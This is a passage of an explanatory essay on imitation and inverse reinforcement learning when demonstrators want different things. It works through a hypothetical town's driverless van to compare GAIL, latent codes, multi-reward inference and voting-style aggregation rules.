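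None of these scores is enough to determine whether a simulator has the right mix of drivers. The 2026 review lists this among the questions that current tests don't adequately address. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that WOSAC scores only selected road users, and supplements its scores with measurements of every moving road user.

Scoring features separately can also hide errors in how they combine. With Kuefler and Kochenderfer's driving styles, an equal mix of aggressive and passive drivers has the same distributions of speeds and gaps as an equal mix of speeders and tailgaters. WOSAC's time-to-collision feature might reveal part of the difference because it depends on both speed and distance. But no feature can reveal a change of style after the eight seconds simulated, such as a passive driver turning aggressive half a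 minute later.

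## Populations whose members want different things

A traffic simulator should include every kind of driver in the right proportion. A machine that acts for people has a harder task when they want different things, because serving one group can mean failing another.

Suppose a town trains a driverless van on recordings of residents' driving. The van will make one trip a day. At the first junction, the driver chooses between a food warehouse, a pharmacy and a bookshop. All three roads lead to a second junction, where the choice is between the school, the clinic and the library. The largest group of residents, with 45% of the recordings, always took food to the school. A second group (35%) took medicine to the clinic, and a third (20%) took books to the library. Each group is satisfied only if its goods reach its own destination. The state includes the van's position but not its load.

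### What each group gets

A learner that reproduces whole trips in the recorded proportions chooses at random each morning whose trip to make. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) call the version with equal weights the uniform mixture. In the van example, each group's chance of getting its trip equals its share of the recordings.

GAIL compares single turns, so a memoryless policy can match the recordings perfectly by choosing turns with probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20% independently at each junction. Food then reaches the school in 20% of trips (0.45 × 0.45), and nearly two-thirds of trips satisfy nobody.

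| Policy | Food to school | Medicine to clinic | Books to library | Satisfies nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over whole trips | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0% |
| Matches every turn, no memory | 20% | 12% | 4% | 64% |
| Matches every turn, wrong destinations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Three equally likely codes, one per group | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Copies the largest group | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

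In the third row, a latent code gives the van a memory, but the code pairs goods with the wrong destinations. It takes food to the clinic on 25% of trips and to the library on 20%, medicine to the school on 35%, and books to the school and the clinic on 10% each. Every road still carries exactly its recorded share of the traffic, so the ideal discriminator outputs ½ everywhere.

The first three rows would be equally good for everyone if each group's reward added up over single turns. Suppose each group owned shops on its two roads and gained half a point whenever the van passed one. All three policies would then give the groups 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 points per trip, because matching the occupancy measure preserves any such reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same argument for rewards that are weighted sums of features (measured properties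 of states and actions).

The argument fails if the features leave out something people care about. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) gives an example in which the learner's features omit part of what determines the reward. A teacher demonstrates the best policy, but the worst of the four policies the paper compares has the same average values for the learner's features, so the learner may end up with either. In the van example, the missing feature is whether the load fits the destination.

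### Recordings as votes

Now suppose the policy can represent only one kind of trip. If it copies a group that makes up a share w of the data, each thing it does is 1/w times as common in its own driving as in the recordings, so the reverse KL is log(1/w). That is 0.80 nats for the food group, 1.05 for the medicine group and 1.61 for the book group. The learner does best by copying the largest group, as in a plurality election, where the option with the most first-choice votes wins even without a majority. Jensen-Shannon divergence ranks the groups in the same order, with values of 0.24, 0.31 and 0.42 nats.

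Training may settle on a different group, because the starting point also affects which mode a reverse-KL learner keeps, as Ke and colleagues note. If the van starts out delivering books, it can get stuck doing so, because gradual training may have to pass through behaviour that no resident showed before it reaches the food trips.

A plurality vote also ignores second choices. If the book group would rather see medicine delivered than food, the residents who prefer medicine to food supplied 55% of the data. The recordings don't show second choices, because each resident drove only the trip they liked best.

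Each group's influence on the learner depends on how much data it supplies rather than how many people it has. Suppose the town has 45, 35 and 20 residents in the three groups, and each resident records ten trips. If the 20 residents in the book group record 40 trips each instead, they supply 800 of 1,600 trips, and a one-mode learner should then deliver books. Slow driving can have the same effect, as in the example of the slow novices. If everyone records ten trips, the groups' roads don't overlap, and book trips take three times as long as the others, book trips make up 43% of the recorded moments and food trips 32%. A policy that can match all three groups exactly is less vulnerable to the effect of slow driving, because a slow trip still passes each junction only once.

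Other methods weight people differently. *Imitating the Imperfect* weights each demonstrator by their share of the dataset. Noothigattu and colleagues take one fixed-length recording from each participant, so all participants have equal weight, but residents who never recorded a trip still have no weight.

Residents who understand this could exploit it. The book group could record extra trips, or give up on books and record medicine deliveries, which would then outnumber food deliveries by 55 to 45. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) discuss such tactics for explicit voting rules. They conjecture that choosing policies is subject to something like the classic theorem that no reasonable voting rule can prevent people from gaining by misreporting their preferences. They expect manipulation to be difficult when a program infers preferences from behaviour, since people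 would have to act in ways that shift the inferred preferences in their favour. In the van example, however, this takes only a few insincere trips. Neither their expectation nor the van example is based on an experiment.

### Why a latent code doesn't stand for an aim

People with the same aim can behave differently. If half the food group drives along the canal and half along the high street, a learner with three codes may use two for food and only one for medicine and books together. The codes would be easy to recognise, but they wouldn't correspond to what the residents want.

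Different aims can also produce the same behaviour. Some residents may take medicine to the clinic because patients need it, and others because that route keeps the van away from children near the school. Their trips are identical until the clinic closes for a day. The first group would then look for another way to reach the patients, while the second would be content to leave the van parked. A code that separates behaviours cannot distinguish the two groups from their trips on ordinary days, however many the town records.

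Labelling trips by driver doesn't solve this either. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who wants to reach the shop safely one day and rushes to a meeting the next.

Hausman and colleagues set out to imitate demonstrators with different reward functions. Their derivation begins with a reward R(s,a,i) that depends on the code i, but the final method's discriminator doesn't receive the code, so it gives the same reward whatever i is. In their experiments, each aim had its own distinct behaviour, so the results don't show what happens when differences in behaviour don't match differences in aim.

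### The reward inside a pooled discriminator

It is tempting to interpret GAIL's discriminator as a description of what the demonstrators value, since its output serves as a reward. With an ideal discriminator, the reward for a turn is log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π), which depends on what the van currently does:

| Van's current trips (food/medicine/books) | Reward for a food turn | Medicine turn | Book turn |
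|---|---|---|---|
| 33/33/33 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 45/35/20 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60/30/10 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 1.10 |

The reward is higher for whatever the van currently does too rarely, which is food in the first row and books in the last, even though the residents' preferences have not changed. When training succeeds, the reward no longer distinguishes between the groups.

A fixed reward can't do much better. The 45/35/20 mixture is optimal only if all three kinds of trip earn the same total, because otherwise dropping the lowest-earning kind would increase the reward. No resident values the three equally. Maximum-entropy methods avoid the problem by also rewarding randomness. For a single choice between the three complete trips, with a weight of 1 on the bonus for randomness, the mixture results if each trip's reward is the logarithm of its share, which is −0.80 for food, −1.05 for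 medicine and −1.61 for books. These rewards describe an imaginary resident who slightly prefers food and chooses erratically. If the town then maximises them without the bonus for randomness, the van always delivers food, which is the plurality result again.

### Inferring several reward functions

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues instead estimate a separate reward function for each group. Their method assumes that the number of groups, K, is known, that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that people choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one.

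1. Start with random feature weights and random shares for the K groups.
2. For each recorded trip, calculate the probability that it came from each group, using the current weights and shares.
3. Set each group's share to its average probability over all trips.
4. Adjust each group's feature weights to make its trips as probable as possible, counting each trip in proportion to its probability of belonging to the group.
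5. Return to step 2.

Suppose a trip has probability 0.1 under the food group's current reward, 0.4 under the medicine group's and 0.05 under the book group's. Multiplying each probability by the group's share gives 0.045, 0.14 and 0.01. Dividing 0.14 by the total, 0.195, gives a 72% probability that the trip belongs to the medicine group. The method can put the canal and high-street drivers in one group if the same reward explains both routes.

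The inferred reward is still a guess, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a single path across a grid to a goal misses the puddles. The method infers that the demonstrator dislikes puddles, because this makes the path more probable, but Babeş-Vroman and colleagues acknowledge that the path could be one of many equally short routes. They report that the method identified unknown rewards quickly in experiments with grid worlds and a simple motorway simulator.

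Later methods change how the grouping works:

- Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, put the assumed similarity between reward functions into the prior, which is the set of beliefs the method starts from. They point out that the same kind of data can come from experts with different tasks or from different experts on one task. With few recordings per person, the prior may therefore decide whether the book group has its own aim or is just a noisy part of the majority.
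- Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a Dirichlet process, so K doesn't have to be fixed in advance.
- Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, start by clustering the demonstrations according to their features. This saves work, but the starting groups reflect behaviour, so the canal and high-street drivers may begin in separate groups and stay there.
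- Among adversarial methods, Situated GAIL by Kobayashi and colleagues learns a reward for each goal, but someone has to label the demonstrations first.

A learner that has inferred several rewards still needs a rule for choosing actions. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues observe a new demonstration, calculate the probability of each aim behind it, and maximise the probability-weighted sum of the rewards. This rule makes sense for one person whose aim is uncertain. But if a town used its groups' shares as the weights, the food trip would score 0.45, the medicine trip 0.35 and the book trip 0.20, so the van would deliver only food.

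The sum also depends on the scale of each reward. Doubling the medicine group's reward raises its score to 0.70 and gives the group the van. But Alamdari and colleagues point out that the scale can't be inferred from behaviour, because a person's best policy stays the same when their reward doubles. The method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues does produce a scale, because it assumes a fixed level of randomness in people's choices, so residents whose driving is more consistent appear to care more.

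### Keeping one group, all groups or the proportions

Ke and colleagues' case for imitating any one mode is convincing when the demonstrator has no clear preference between the options. They add that recovering every mode would be too slow when there are many. For the van, though, copying the food group leaves the other 55% with nothing every day. It does satisfy someone on every trip, whereas matching single turns does so on only 36.5% of trips. That is a good reason to avoid mixing trips, but it doesn't justify choosing the group with the most data. The town could pick a group by some other procedure and train on its recordings alone. In Ke and colleagues' bandit and gridworld, both demonstrated options were equally good, so those experiments don't test whether their conclusion extends to conflicting aims.

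Another approach keeps all the modes and lets a user choose the code. In a private car this removes the conflict, because each passenger can select their own style. Experiments by Li and colleagues and by Hausman and colleagues show that codes can select behaviours in simulations with two to four modes. In a shared van, somebody still has to set the code each morning, so the residents' disagreement is now about the setting instead of the training data. That at least makes it visible, and the residents can agree on a rota and change it without retraining the van. This approach assumes that each setting produces the behaviour described on its label, including on days when the clinic is closed.

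When a van serves the town, reproducing the proportions means choosing deliveries by lottery. One objection is that people shouldn't leave important decisions to chance. If an epidemic makes medicine urgent today, a 35% chance of delivery is little comfort. The lottery is easier to defend when the choice recurs. The book group has a 21% chance of getting no delivery in a given week, but it can expect 73 deliveries a year.

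*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), a paper on combining several reward functions, distinguishes two ways of judging outcomes for a group, which explains this difference. One can judge each run's outcome for the whole group and then average the judgements, which suits a one-time decision. Or one can average each person's reward over many runs and then judge those averages, which suits a repeated decision. Suppose the town judges an outcome by how its worst-off group fares. Each trip leaves two groups with nothing and scores zero, so under the first method the lottery is no better than always delivering food. If the town judges yearly averages instead, the lottery scores 0.20 and always delivering food still scores zero.

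Noothigattu and colleagues defend the proportions on different grounds, for people who want nearly the same thing. They assume that each person's feature weights equal a shared set of true weights plus random noise. They then prove that the uniform mixture comes reasonably close to the best policy if the noise is small, and that a policy with matching average features earns almost the same reward as the mixture. The second guarantee needs a lot of data. With ten features, γ = 0.9 and an allowed error of 1 in a total reward of at most about 32, their formula requires some 266,000 people for 95% confidence.

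They also show that more data can't always reveal the best policy. In their construction, each of three actions is the favourite of exactly a third of the population. Two different sets of true weights produce this split, and the best action differs between them, so no method that receives only the demonstrated policies can tell which set is correct.

Even among like-minded people, the most popular action may be the wrong one. Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 500 people choosing among three actions. One action provided one unit each of two goods, while each of the others provided two units of one good and took away δ units of the other. The true weights on the two goods were equal, so the balanced action was best, but noise in individual weights led many people to overvalue one good and choose an extreme action. When δ was well below 1, the most common choice was one of the extremes.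 An algorithm that accounted for the noise still found the balanced action every time, except at very small values of δ. The algorithm requires a known noise distribution and works only for single choices.

In the opinion of Noothigattu and colleagues, matching pooled features combines people's policies much better than the lottery does, because the lottery follows only one person at a time. But they also warn that pooling "wildly divergent" rewards may produce incoherent behaviour. The van is a counterexample to their view when aims depend on consistent action.

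### Combining aims by an explicit rule

Alamdari and colleagues assume that each person's reward function is already known and ask how to combine these functions into one policy. Because they distrust the scales of the rewards, their rules use only how each person ranks the possible policies. They represent each policy as a point in the space of valid occupancy measures. Since there are infinitely many policies, they define a policy's rank for a person as the fraction of this space's volume that the person likes less.

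In the van example, if the town chooses directly between the three correct trips, a policy is three shares of days that add up to 1. A group that gets its trip on a share x of days ranks the policy above 1 − (1 − x)² of all policies, which is 56% when x is a third and 75% when x is a half. With 45%, 35% and 20% of residents in the three groups, the rules divide the days as follows.

| Rule | What it looks for | Food | Medicine | Books |
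|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | most people with their ideal policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Approval | most people who rank the policy above 75% of others | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Borda count | highest sum of ranks | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| Nash welfare | highest geometric mean of people's rewards | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Proportional veto core | any x% of people can veto x% of policies | at least 26% | at least 19% | at least 11% |
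| Maximum quantile fairness | highest rank for the least satisfied person | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The lottery has the highest Nash welfare of any policy. Alamdari and colleagues use Nash welfare to measure fairness, though not as one of their own rules, so the lottery has a justification besides being easy to imitate. But a town that wants to protect its smallest group would choose quantile fairness. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for any number of people, there is a policy that everyone ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies.

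They tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can visit only one of five warehouses at a time, people disagree about which ones matter, and their rewards have different scales. With ten people, maximising the sum of rewards gave a Gini index of 0.20, where 0 means equal outcomes. The Borda count gave 0.10 and maximum quantile fairness 0.06. In a version with five people who each cared about one warehouse, the figures were 0.44, 0.02 and 0.02. Plurality produced a policy that served one person perfectly and almost no one else. These results show that the rules can produce fairer outcomes when the rewards are known. The simulation didn't test the whole process from demonstrations to policy, because the program received the rewards directly.

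Using ranks removes the uncertainty about scale, but the program can still mistake a habit for an aim, which is the most serious problem with this approach. Even a fair rule would then produce a result based on the wrong wish. The town can reduce this risk by asking residents what they want, which would also reveal their second choices. An explicit rule can then select a compromise that nobody demonstrated, such as a trip with a smaller load of each kind of goods, which GAIL would not reward.

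Ignoring scale means that a patient who urgently needs medicine counts the same as a reader with a mild preference for novels. Alamdari and colleagues accept this drawback because they see no reliable way to compare the strength of different people's wishes.

Measuring by volume also makes the result depend on how the designers describe the options. If they list two roads to the library as separate trips, the space of policies gains a dimension, and a random policy delivers books half the time on average. Maximum quantile fairness then raises the book group's share from 33% to 53%, although no one's wishes have changed. The town could limit this effect by merging options that every resident considers equivalent before applying the rule.
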